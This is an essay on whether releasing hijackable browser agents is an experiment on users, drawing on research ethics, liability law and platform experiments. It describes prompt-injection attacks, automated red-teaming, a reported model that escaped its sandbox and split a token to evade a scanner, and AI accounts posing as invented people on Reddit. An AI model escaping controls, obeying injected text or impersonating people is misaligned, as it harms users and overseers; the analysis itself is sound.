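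Van de Poel, the leading defender of the view that introducing new technologies is a form of experiment, considers informed consent too narrow a basis for judging them. He argues that it is hard to identify everyone a technology affects, that requiring each person's agreement would give each a veto however large the benefit to others, and that the information people need may not yet exist. His position therefore gives little support to a demand for every affected person's consent.

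Mollen lists Hansson among the critics who say that "experiment" is used so broadly that it loses its analytical value. *Experiments* (Hansson, 2015) uses a strict definition, in which an experimenter intervenes on an object of study to obtain an outcome that is at least partly predictable, so that others can repeat the procedure. Trying a new recipe at home is an experiment only in the everyday sense. A general release of an agent does not clearly meet the strict definition either, since the company may just put the agent into people's inboxes and see what happens. A trial that gave half the users a new safeguard and compared how often attackers succeeded in each group would meet it.

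One of Hansson's examples shows the problem with using this definition to decide who needs protection. Israel's transport ministry raised the speed limit between cities from 90 to 100 kilometres an hour in 1993, and to 110 in 1995. The head of the road safety authority called the change an "experiment", but it had no study design, no protocol and no rule for stopping if the results were bad. Physicians asked for the ethical review that medical experiments receive, but the authorities ignored them, and road deaths rose.

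By the strict definition, the physicians were asking for research review of a policy that was not an experiment. A defender of the launch view could say that they should have objected to the deaths without bringing up research. But the policy was worse because it had no protocol or stopping point. The strict definition may be useful to scientists, but it is a poor guide to what the officials owed the public, because it excuses them on the grounds that they studied their policy badly.

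### Why research faces stricter rules

Hansson also asks what justifies stricter rules for research than for similar activities, which he calls the "boundary problem". Mollen gives the example of interviews, for which a scientist may need a board's approval but a journalist does not. Research also faces stricter rules than similar activities in traffic, fishing, sport and business. If nobody can justify these rules even for research, they look like a poor model for software. Hansson finds the usual justifications weak, but he would rather use research ethics to raise standards elsewhere than relax it. Mollen finds no relevant difference between regulated and unregulated research, and also wants to raise the lower standards.

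Wilson and Hunter (2010) argue in *Research Exceptionalism* that the reasons people usually give do not justify regulating research more strictly than other equally risky activities. They also point to the cost of review, citing an estimate that a British committee spent £800 considering an application and the researcher spent £850 preparing it. But they identify three neglected reasons for treating research as special, some of which apply to AI agents better than others.

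One reason to require consent for research is that it typically imposes risks on people who do not benefit from it. This reason is weak for subscribers who want an agent to handle their email, because they do benefit. It is much stronger for third parties, such as the chief executive who receives a forged resignation and has gained nothing from the agent.

Research also depends on public trust. Sellers need trust too, but a customer who distrusts one agent can often buy another or do without, so the seller bears most of the loss. Trust is a stronger reason for special rules if one company's failures would put people off useful research elsewhere. That is possible, but hard to show for agents.

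Finally, Wilson and Hunter think that decisions about research are morally complex enough to need a committee. Deciding how many successful attacks to tolerate in return for a more useful agent is also complex, so somebody outside the company might need to check its judgement, though not necessarily an ethics committee. Wilson and Hunter say that driving should be regulated fairly stringently, but that "there is no need for driving ethics committees". Supporters of the launch view can likewise argue that agents need regulation but not ethics committees.

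### Software that ships with known flaws

Software companies regularly release programs with faults they know about. Shortly before Windows 2000 went on sale, ZDNet reported on an internal Microsoft memo citing more than 63,000 potential defects, many of them minor. Under the industry's practice of coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a security flaw tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a patch, and the details become public later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives makers 90 days. Browser makers don't ask their users to consent to research in the meantime.

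This routine assumes that the maker can fix the flaw before a deadline, such as 90 days. That is sometimes true of individual prompt injections. OpenAI, for example, tested new safeguards after GPT-Red had manipulated the office vending machine. But blocking one malicious email does not stop an attacker from writing another that works differently. The comparison with ordinary bugs therefore holds for particular flaws but not for prompt injection as a class.

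Spectre, a family of weaknesses in computer processors that researchers disclosed in January 2018, is a closer comparison. It can let one program infer data belonging to another. Manufacturers issued partial fixes, some of which slowed computers down, and researchers kept finding new variants. The manufacturers went on selling processors, and few people would call those sales experiments on the buyers. Selling a product without a complete fix for a known weakness is therefore not, by itself, an experiment.

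The two dangers nevertheless differ in size. A Spectre attack generally requires considerable skill and a way to run code on the victim's machine. A prompt injection may require only an email, and the agent that reads it may have permission to act in the victim's name. So although Spectre is a good precedent for selling a product with a weakness that cannot be fixed, it does little to justify selling an agent with these permissions.

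European law is also becoming stricter about known flaws. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to release covered products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Most of its duties are due to apply from December 2027. An unfixed flaw in a browser agent clearly could violate that rule. It is less clear whether regulators would treat a whole class of attack as a "vulnerability", since that could keep every browser agent off the market.

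### What product law asks of a maker

American product liability law varies by state, but many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary by the American Law Institute. Under its test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The same test applies to instructions and warnings. A seller may also have to warn customers about dangers it discovers after the sale.

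The design test suits known weaknesses well, and it is more precise than asking whether the release was an experiment. A maker cannot defend itself merely by pointing out that prompt injection has no complete remedy, because the alternative design only has to reduce the risk. A court could ask why an agent that had just read a stranger's email was able to send a resignation letter without checking with its user. The maker could reply that constant confirmations would make the agent useless, and the court would have to weigh the reduced risk against the lost usefulness.

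An older rule partly accommodates products that nobody can make safe. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) describes "unavoidably unsafe" products, such as the rabies vaccine of the time, which are not defective if the maker prepares them properly and gives proper warnings. It also mentions new or experimental drugs that doctors have little experience with. But courts have applied the rule mainly to drugs and medical devices, and drug makers ordinarily have to run trials under research rules before they can sell a drug. An agent maker that relied on this precedent would be claiming a tolerance that exists partly because drug makers follow research ethics.

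An injured user faces two obstacles under product liability law. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida did allow product claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed, but only where they concerned the app's design. The larger obstacle is that product liability generally compensates for physical injury and damage to other property, not for purely financial loss, and a hijacked agent is most likely to make someone lose money, a job or their privacy. The user might sue for breach of contract instead, but terms of service often limit what a company must pay.

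The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can reach financial harm. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it meets all three parts of a test:

1. It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Stolen money can be a substantial injury, even if each of many people loses only a little. Whether users could have avoided it is harder to say. They can't see an instruction hidden in a web page, but they can decline to connect their bank account, and the company will say it told them to be careful. The strength of that defense depends on whether people understand the warnings. On the third part, a company that didn't install a cheap patch would be in a much weaker position than one that added every practical safeguard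 and still suffered some attacks.

The company may still be liable even though a criminal carried out the attack. In 2015, a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue the hotel group Wyndham for poor security after hackers had stolen its customers' data. Because the test covers practices "likely" to cause harm, the agency can also act before anyone is hurt. But individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, so it gives a user no remedy unless the agency takes up the case.

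The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further than American law in several respects. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A company may not exclude its liability by contract, and it owes no less when a third party, such as a hacker, helped to cause the damage.

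Companies can ordinarily defend themselves by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. OpenAI could hardly say this about prompt injection after publishing its views on the subject. It could still argue that the agent was not defective, since the public had no reason to expect perfect resistance to attack. Under the directive's preamble, a warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe, so warnings would give that argument only limited support.

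The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial software update may bring an older product under the new ones. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company and would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

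Even where it is fully in force, the directive covers only certain harms to individuals: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A person whose agent obeyed a hidden instruction to delete family photographs might have a claim, but someone who lost a job through a forged resignation would probably have none under the directive unless the episode made them ill.

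### Whether this gives users as much as consent would

Consent comes before the risk, while most product law takes effect after an injury, when a lawyer or an agency examines what the maker did. A company may build a safer agent to avoid having to pay later, but only to the extent that it expects to pay, and product liability does not cover many of the losses that hijacked agents cause. The duty to warn does apply before use, but it requires much less than research consent because the seller need not explain the alternatives or check that the buyer has understood.

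Product law does better in other respects. A successful product claim brings compensation, whereas the Common Rule does not require researchers to compensate the people they injure. Product law can also protect bystanders. European claimants need not have bought the product, and many American courts allow bystanders to sue. An executive who receives a forged email cannot consent in advance to an agent they have never heard of, but could bring a claim if the agent caused damage of a kind the law recognises.

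The main protection subscribers lack is the chance to make a well-informed choice before harm occurs. A seller could give them that chance without calling the release research. It could state the measured attack success rate, explain which permissions are most dangerous, and leave those permissions off until the user turns them on. Informing users better would do little for third parties, who depend on how the maker designs the agent and on liability law that covers financial as well as physical harm.

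## The view that learning from release is justified under conditions

A company can admit that releasing a hijackable agent is an experiment, or something close to one, and still defend the release. On this view, whether the experiment is acceptable depends on whether the company starts small, limits the damage, monitors what happens and answers to anyone outside it. People who hold this view deny that a consent form from each user would settle the matter. AI companies have made the case for learning from release, while the conditions come from van de Poel and are stricter than those the companies usually set for themselves.

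### Why companies want to learn from real use

The companies' main reason is that users and attackers do things testers don't think of. OpenAI says in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse its systems, so it releases them to "a steadily broadening group of people" and improves them as it goes. Anthropic applies this reasoning to prompt injection in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, which announced an agent that works in the user's own browser. The company says its testers cannot reproduce the variety of sites people visit and requests they make, and that criminals keep inventing attacks.

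Companies also argue that people need time to adjust. In its early statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI that is generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that this would let the public and policymakers try these systems, see their drawbacks and make rules "while the stakes are relatively low". According to STVP's *Is developing AI worth the money* (2024), Altman told a Stanford audience that OpenAI owes society a gradual release because "AI and surprise don't go well together".

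Small early failures also do less harm than large late ones. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, and it initially withheld GPT-2, a weak model by current standards, out of caution. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* instead describes AGI as one point in a series of systems, with the company able to learn from each how to make the next one safe. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

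The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worries about human extinction, disagrees in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. It says that anyone who sees a decent chance that superintelligence will kill everyone should wait until they know how to prevent that. Nobody can learn from a mistake of that size. The argument for learning from release is stronger for browser agents, because society could recover from thousands of hijackings. But a hijacking isn't a small failure for the person whose inbox an attacker empties, and the benefit goes to later users.

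OpenAI's most detailed example of the policy involves its own staff. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which the company first tried in limited internal use. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack. The model spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it ran in, and then posted the results to a public GitHub page. In another case, it split a login token in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI's existing tests had caught neither behaviour. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than single actions, and then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of its controls.

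This is good evidence that use reveals what tests miss. It is weaker evidence for learning from customers, because OpenAI learned all of it without involving customers. The trial still reached outsiders, because other people working on the same public benchmark saw the model's post before OpenAI took it down, and they built on it.

Nor do these reasons tell a company how many people to expose. Suppose that some failure strikes one user in 10,000, at random. The chance that it appears at least once among *n* users is

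1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

which is about 10% for 1,000 users and 63% for 10,000. With a million users the company is virtually certain to see the failure, but about 100 people will have suffered it when one or two would have been enough to reveal it. So the case for learning from release is also a case for pausing at each size until the company has learned what it can there. Attackers complicate the sum. Criminals have little reason to write attacks for a product with 1,000 users, so a small pilot is probably safer than the formula suggests, and it also teaches the company less about the very people it says it needs to observe.

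### Claude for Chrome, stage by stage

Anthropic released its browser agent in stages, starting on 26 August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, which cost up to $200 a month according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* (2025). Others could join a waiting list. The agent was a Chrome extension that let Claude, Anthropic's model, read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. Anthropic called it a research preview and said it still had to fix vulnerabilities before a general release.

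Anthropic's staff had already used early versions of the agent for calendars and expense reports, and its testers had tried 29 kinds of attack. In one, an email posing as a notice from the employer's security team asked for a "mailbox hygiene" clean-up, and Claude deleted the user's messages without asking. New safeguards stopped that attack, but about one in nine test attacks still succeeded.

Anthropic blocked financial, adult and pirate sites during the pilot. Users chose which other sites Claude could enter, and Claude needed their approval before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. An experimental "autonomous mode" let users turn off most of these protections, but kept some for highly sensitive actions. Anthropic asked for testers whose set-ups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, and advised them to keep Claude away from legal, medical and financial information.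 In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he still expects that the whole idea of such an extension is "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely", but he credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the risks.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, which use the product's later name, give the next steps:

- On 16 September 2025, Anthropic extended access to 10,000 Max users. Claude could now continue a long task while the user looked at another tab.
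- On 29 September it admitted the Max users still on the waiting list. Claude could work across several tabs at once and notify users when it needed permission.
- On 24 November it opened the extension to all Max subscribers and relabelled it a beta, meaning a usable product still under test. Users could schedule recurring tasks, or approve a plan once and let Claude carry it out without asking again.
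- On 18 December it added all other paid plans, including those for businesses, whose administrators could restrict the sites Claude visited.

Anthropic had loosened some restrictions by the general release in 2026. It was still blocking banking sites when it opened the extension to all paying users, according to ITdaily's *Anthropic releases Claude as a Chrome extension for paying users*, but Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* now says Claude may enter financial sites if the user gives permission. Anthropic still blocks adult and pirate sites and prohibits share trading, and it promises in *Claude in Chrome* that Claude will wait for the user before purchases and other "one-way doors".

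The default mode has changed more than the list of sites has. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* explains that the extension now starts in a mode that lets Claude take actions that pass an automatic safety check, and users who want to approve each step must switch modes. In *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic attributes this greater freedom to better training and new classifiers, programs that flag suspicious text or actions.

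OpenAI released ChatGPT agent much faster, over days rather than months, but it capped use at 400 messages a month for Pro subscribers and 40 for other subscribers. It also required users to watch while the agent did certain critical tasks, such as sending email, and trained the agent to refuse bank transfers. These measures reduce the harm to each user but not the number of users at risk. OpenAI could reply that its earlier research preview, Operator, was the small first stage.

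### Sixteen conditions in place of consent

Whether Anthropic's caution was enough depends on the standard. Van de Poel starts from the same four principles as Mollen. To find out what they require in practice, van de Poel took three codes for research on people (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the Common Rule's criteria for approving a study) and sorted their articles by principle. Van de Poel then rewrote the articles for new technologies, where nobody can list the subjects or the risks in advance, and ended up with sixteen conditions. The first seven concern harm, the next two mainly benefit and responsibility, the next four autonomy, and the last three justice.

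Some requirements differ considerably from those in clinical research. Clinical researchers have to show that the benefits justify the risks, but van de Poel requires only that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit, because people rarely know enough about the likelihood of a new technology's benefits and harms to weigh them. The conditions on scaling up, lock-in and resilience draw on writers outside medicine, including the philosopher Karl Popper, who recommended reforming society piece by piece and learning from the errors.

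Van de Poel leaves individual consent off his list of conditions because of his objections to it. The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger had tried to preserve consent by letting a group give it on behalf of everyone who shares its interests and risks. Van de Poel points out that they did not specify how the group should decide. If the decision has to be unanimous, a single member can still block a technology that would benefit everyone else. If a majority is enough, the procedure may be good, but it is doubtful whether it still counts as consent.

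Van de Poel therefore sets several conditions that together serve the purpose of individual consent. People must be informed (condition 10), and a democratically legitimate body must approve the experiment (11), so that a collective decision replaces the individual's. Because a majority might sacrifice a few people for the general good, subjects must also have some influence over how the experiment proceeds and when it stops (12), and be able to leave it (13). The conditions on justice protect them further.

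Van de Poel objects to individual consent partly because nobody can list the subjects and because each subject would hold a veto. These two objections apply poorly to the users of AI agents. Anthropic knew who its pilot users were, and one person's refusal would not have stopped the other 999 from taking part, whereas one resident's veto of a chemical plant would block it for the whole town. A company can therefore hardly use van de Poel's argument to excuse not asking its own users properly, though the argument remains persuasive about the people who write to those users.

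Even where consent is possible, it may not be enough. Van de Poel cites the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues, who hold that consent is neither necessary nor sufficient to make clinical research acceptable. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the framework to AI at work, where an employer can ask every employee for consent, but an employee may find it hard to say no.

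The table below uses what Anthropic has published to apply the conditions to Claude for Chrome, from the pilot to the general release. Van de Poel offers the conditions as grounds for argument and says stronger moral reasons can override them. He warns against using them as a checklist, so the number of conditions met is not a score.

| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn the risks and benefits | Partly met | Anthropic tested with staff and simulated attacks first, but better automated testing could have taught it more before it widened access. |
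| 2. Monitoring of data and risks, with care for privacy | Partly met | Anthropic looks for attacks in real use, but Claude's screenshots capture whatever is on the page, including other people's information. |
| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Met | Anthropic changed the safeguards between stages. |
| 4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible | Partly met | Blocked sites and confirmations limited the damage, but even pilot users could opt out of many confirmations. |
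| 5. Deliberate scaling up | Met | Access grew in five steps over nearly four months, before the general release. |
| 6. Flexible set-up without lock-in | Partly met | Anthropic can change the software quickly, but scheduled tasks and company-wide adoption make it harder to give up. |
| 7. No damage to resilience | Unknown | Anthropic's announcements do not cover how well people recover from a hijacking. |
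| 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Met | The agent can take over routine work, and Anthropic publishes some of its security findings. |
| 9. Clear distribution of responsibilities | Partly met | Anthropic runs the safeguards and holds users responsible for Claude's actions on their behalf. It is unclear how this applies when an attacker gave the order. |
| 10. Subjects are informed | Partly met | Users received detailed warnings, but the people who write to them did not. |
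| 11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies | Not met | Anthropic's announcements mention no approval but its own. |
| 12. Subjects can influence the experiment | Partly met | Users can report problems and change settings, but Anthropic decides when to expand or stop. |
| 13. Subjects can withdraw | Partly met | Users can remove the extension. Third parties cannot. |
| 14. Protection of vulnerable subjects | Partly met | Anthropic discouraged people with sensitive set-ups from joining the pilot, and later relied largely on advice and default settings. |
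| 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Partly met | Subscribers get both. Third parties may get only the hazards. |
| 16. Reversible harm, or compensation | Unknown | Nobody can recall leaked data, and Anthropic's safety guidance does not mention compensation. |

The failure on condition 11 is serious because van de Poel offers collective approval as a replacement for individual consent. A company that obtains neither decides for everyone. Anthropic could answer that its users decided for themselves when they joined a waiting list and read the warnings. That reply is fair with respect to users, if they understood the warnings.

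Mollen thinks real-world researchers often cannot honour the right to withdraw. A subscriber can easily use that right, but it is close to useless to people who email the subscriber, because they would have to stop sending email. For them, the only substitute on offer is approval by some outside body.

OpenAI expressed a similar idea in 2023, when it wrote that everyone affected by AI should have "a significant say" in its development and that companies like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. Such audits fall short of democratic approval, but they are a stronger check than a company's own judgement.

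Condition 3 is easier to satisfy than it looks, because it strictly requires only that the developer adapt its safeguards. Anthropic did so, but its pilot had a flaw that Israel's speed-limit "experiment" shared: no result was named in advance that would have ended it.

### Oversight that follows risk

Medicine has produced a related argument. In a learning health system, a hospital continuously studies its ordinary care and changes it as it learns, so nearly everything it does is partly treatment and partly study. Nancy Kass, Ruth Faden and colleagues (2013), in *The Research-Treatment Distinction*, argued that the label "research" is a poor guide to which of these activities need ethical oversight. Many studies add almost nothing to the risk of a treatment that patients would have received anyway, and some ordinary care is dangerous and unproven, although people tend to assume that research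 carries more risk and burden. Kass, Faden and colleagues would instead base oversight on an activity's risk and burden to patients.

For AI agents, this would mean that a company counting how often a safeguard blocks a page needs light supervision, because counting adds little danger. Switching the safeguard off for half the users to see what happens would need strict review and probably consent. Letting an agent send email would need scrutiny even if the company kept no logs.

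The approach also prevents a company from escaping research duties by knowing more about the harm it is about to cause, which could happen if those duties depended on the word "experiment". A known, unfixed flaw makes a release riskier, so it would bring more oversight. A company that appealed to learning health systems in the hope of lighter rules might therefore face stricter ones.

The comparison is weaker on the question of what subjects owe. A companion paper by Faden, Kass and colleagues, *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (2013), argues that patients have some obligation to contribute to learning because they benefit from what the system learned from earlier patients. That reasoning suits a hospital with professional duties to the people it studies. An Anthropic subscriber also benefits from earlier users' experience, but has already paid for the service. The executive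 who receives a forged resignation has gained nothing from the system and can hardly owe it anything.

### Whether automated attackers could take the users' place

Van de Poel's first condition permits an experiment on the public only after people have exhausted other reasonable ways of learning. Those other ways have improved. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-Red, its model for finding prompt injections, against a group of defending models. It rewarded GPT-Red for each valid attack and the defenders for resisting while they finished their tasks, so each side forced the other to improve. It then compared how well GPT-Red and human testers could attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios that were new to GPT-Red. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%.

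In November 2025, eight months before OpenAI published this result, Anthropic wrote that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at finding creative attacks. That may have been true of the systems Anthropic had then, but nobody can assume it now. The first condition has therefore become stricter. In August 2025, a company could plausibly say that it needed users to show it how its agent fails. If it released a similar agent today without a strong automated search, it would be using customers to find failures that the search could have found.

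Automated search still leaves a good deal unknown. For every scenario, OpenAI specified what the attacker controls and what counts as success, so GPT-Red will not reveal a danger that nobody thought to specify. It also cannot establish which attacks criminals will use, which accounts people will connect, or how much victims will lose. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but OpenAI had trained it on GPT-Red's attacks, and a different attacker might succeed more often. OpenAI still uses human testers and monitors real use.

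However, GPT-Red developed its attack on the office vending machine in a simulation, and the attack then succeeded against the live agent. A sufficiently realistic copy can evidently expose real weaknesses. Beyond that, a company would learn from users mostly how criminals behave and what damage they do, and it could learn part of that from decoy accounts that contain nobody's data.

### Whether competition sets the pace

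Anthropic gave a competitive reason for its pilot as well as a scientific one. It regarded browser agents as inevitable and said that work on their safety was urgent because rival products were "already emerging". ITdaily noted that by the time Anthropic opened the extension to all paying users, OpenAI had launched its Atlas browser and Perplexity was offering its Comet browser for free.

This does not prove that rivals drove the timetable. One could check this by comparing each expansion with a safety threshold set in advance, but Anthropic did not publish one. In August 2025 it wanted the attack success rate "much closer to zero" before widening access and gave no figure. In November it reported a large fall in the rate, wrote that even a 1% success rate was a "meaningful risk", and extended access to all Max subscribers. The improvement may well have been enough to justify the expansion,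 but without a threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic chose the date because of its test results or its competitors.

Van de Poel's conditions also put the burden of proof on the company, which must first exhaust safer means of learning and contain the risks that remain. By contrast, Fortune (2025) reports a complaint by Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, that OpenAI's account of iterative deployment biases it towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

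The companies see competition as a benefit as well as a threat to safety. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, describes them as rivals whose competition "drives progress" and gives people choice. They can also choose to slow down. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. The delay shows some willingness to accept a commercial cost, but it is only indirect evidence about browser agents, because delaying a future model is different from withdrawing a feature that customers already use.

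### Whether the lessons return to those who took the risk

Anthropic adds each new attack that succeeds against a current model to a library, which it uses to train later models and safeguards. The attacks come from automated attackers, outside testers and the monitoring of real use. Anthropic does not report how many come from each source, so it is hard to tell how much real use revealed that testers could not have found. Subscribers who stay get the improved safeguards, but someone who left after a criminal copied their email does not benefit from them. People who use another company's agent benefit only from what Anthropic publishes.

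Users also get some of the improvement as convenience rather than safety. The number of hijackings a user can expect is roughly the number of attacks the agent meets multiplied by the share that succeed. If better safeguards cut that share to a tenth of what it was, and the user then lets the agent read ten times as many pages, the user is no safer. Anthropic moved toward convenience when it made automatic approval the default. Many subscribers will think the trade worthwhile because they get more work done for the same risk.

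Their correspondents, whose confidential messages may be in the same inbox, share that risk but had no part in the decision to accept it. If a hijacked agent harms one of them, Anthropic's guidance that users "remain responsible" for what Claude does on their behalf suggests that the user is responsible, even though the user may know no more about the attack than the victim does.

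## What the dispute over platform experiments shows

People who call the release of a hijackable agent an experiment disagree with people who call it a launch about whether a company's wish to learn from its users matters morally. Internet companies faced a similar dispute over much less dangerous tests. Critics complained that the companies had studied people without asking, manipulated them, and put them at risk, but they did not always separate these complaints. Releasing an agent involves considerable risk and little manipulation by its maker, so it matters which complaint was sound.

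### Facebook's experiment with emotions

In July 2014, Inder Verma, editor-in-chief of the scientific journal PNAS, warned readers in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* about a paper the journal had published the month before. Adam Kramer of Facebook had written it with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who were both at Cornell University at the time of the study. They reported an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, none of whom knew about it.

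Kramer and his co-authors wanted to find out whether emotions spread between people without meeting in person. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the News Feeds of users in the study. The News Feed is the stream of posts from a user's friends. Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word from a standard list, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. In one group, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden each time the user loaded the feed, depending on the user's ID number. In another group, Facebook hid negative posts in the same way. In two control groups, it hid a similar proportion of posts at random. Users could still find the hidden posts on their friends' pages, and the experiment did not affect private messages.

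The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. On average, someone in this group who wrote a thousand words that week would have used about one fewer positive word. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, which is very small by the usual conventions of psychology.

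Kramer and his co-authors anticipated the objection that the effects were small, and argued that small effects add up on a network of Facebook's size. They estimated that even the smallest effect would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. It is less certain that anyone's mood changed, because the researchers measured words rather than feelings. *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* quotes a critic named Grohol, who thought the researchers had "put too much faith" in their tools. An average also reveals little about the users most likely to suffer, such as those who were already depressed, and the paper reports no separate results for them.

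### What users had agreed to, and what Cornell reviewed

The paper claimed that the experiment was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy and that users had given informed consent by agreeing to the policy when they opened their accounts. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann checked this claim against the Common Rule in *As Flies to Wanton Boys* (The Laboratorium, 2014). The policy said that Facebook might use people's information for "internal operations", including research. It described no procedures or risks, gave no contact for questions and offered no way to opt out. Forbes soon reported that Facebook had added the word "research" to the policy four months after the experiment, which took place in January 2012.

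Accounts of the ethical review differ. Retraction Watch quotes Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for PNAS, as saying that the authors had reported approval from Cornell's review board for a "pre-existing dataset". According to Verma, the authors told the journal that Cornell's rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Cornell's reason, in a statement reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, was that Hancock had seen only results, never data, and so was "not directly engaged in human research". Cornell said the two academics had taken part in initial discussions, analysed the results and helped with writing, but the paper credits all three authors with designing the research.

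Whichever account is right, no independent committee weighed the risks before Facebook began hiding posts. Mollen worries that researchers could exploit this gap between institutions on purpose. Verma accepted that Facebook, as a private company, was not obliged to follow the Common Rule, and the journal did not retract the paper. But Verma was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

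### False match scores and invented people

A few weeks later, the dating site OkCupid defended Facebook by describing its own tests. Rudder (2014), in *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, wrote that anyone who uses the internet is the subject of hundreds of experiments at any time. OkCupid gave each pair of users a "match percentage" and wanted to know whether its formula worked or whether people got on because the site had told them they would. It took pairs with a true score of 30% and told them it was 90%, and it told some good matches that they were bad ones. People who saw a high score sent more first messages and were more likely to exchange four messages, which OkCupid counted as a real conversation. When the experiment ended, OkCupid told the pairs their correct scores. One user, Mark, commented under the post that the site wanted people to trust its match scores, "so don't lie to them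 about it".

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without saying that a language model had written them, which broke the forum's rules. The models posed as invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first read the user's posting history and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the argument would suit them. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did.

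The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment after it was over, and the moderators told members in April 2025. Unlike Facebook's experiment, this one had gone to an ethics committee beforehand. The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The moderators said the team had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee.

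The university at first gave the lead researcher a formal warning and declined to block publication because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. Reddit's chief lawyer then condemned the experiment and announced legal demands. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews.

### Studying, manipulating and exposing to risk

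The lies in the OkCupid and Reddit cases were wrong whether or not anybody measured their effects. If OkCupid had inflated the scores of bad matches to sell subscriptions and kept no records, its users would have had at least as strong a complaint. Reddit users would object to a marketing firm that invented a rape victim to win arguments at least as much as to a university that did so.

The Facebook case divides people more. In *Ethical Culture Clashes in Social Media Research*, Grimmelmann (2015) explains why by distinguishing three practices. *Observation* is passive and mainly threatens privacy. *Manipulation* changes what people experience and threatens their autonomy. *Experimentation* is manipulation followed by observation, and it threatens both. Many users were angry that Facebook had tampered with their feeds at all. People in the industry found this anger bizarre because Facebook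 reorders every feed all the time. They took the manipulation for granted and thought the experiment added only harmless observation.

Grimmelmann also asks whether a practice serves its goal directly or by producing knowledge for later, and whom it is meant to benefit. Rudder's defence was that false scores helped OkCupid's users by showing whether the formula worked. This may be true of users in general, but some users had pointless conversations with bad matches, and nobody had asked them to make that sacrifice. Medicine has the same conflict between present and future patients, and usually handles it through informed consent.

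The wish to learn matters because, in all three cases, it was why anyone did these things to users. OkCupid had no other motive for calling a 30% match a 90% match, and without the Zurich study nobody on the forum would have confided in an invented trauma counsellor. But an agent's users face the risk of hijacking mostly because a company sells the agent, so the wish to learn explains much less of what happens to them.

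### Grimmelmann's case for equal treatment

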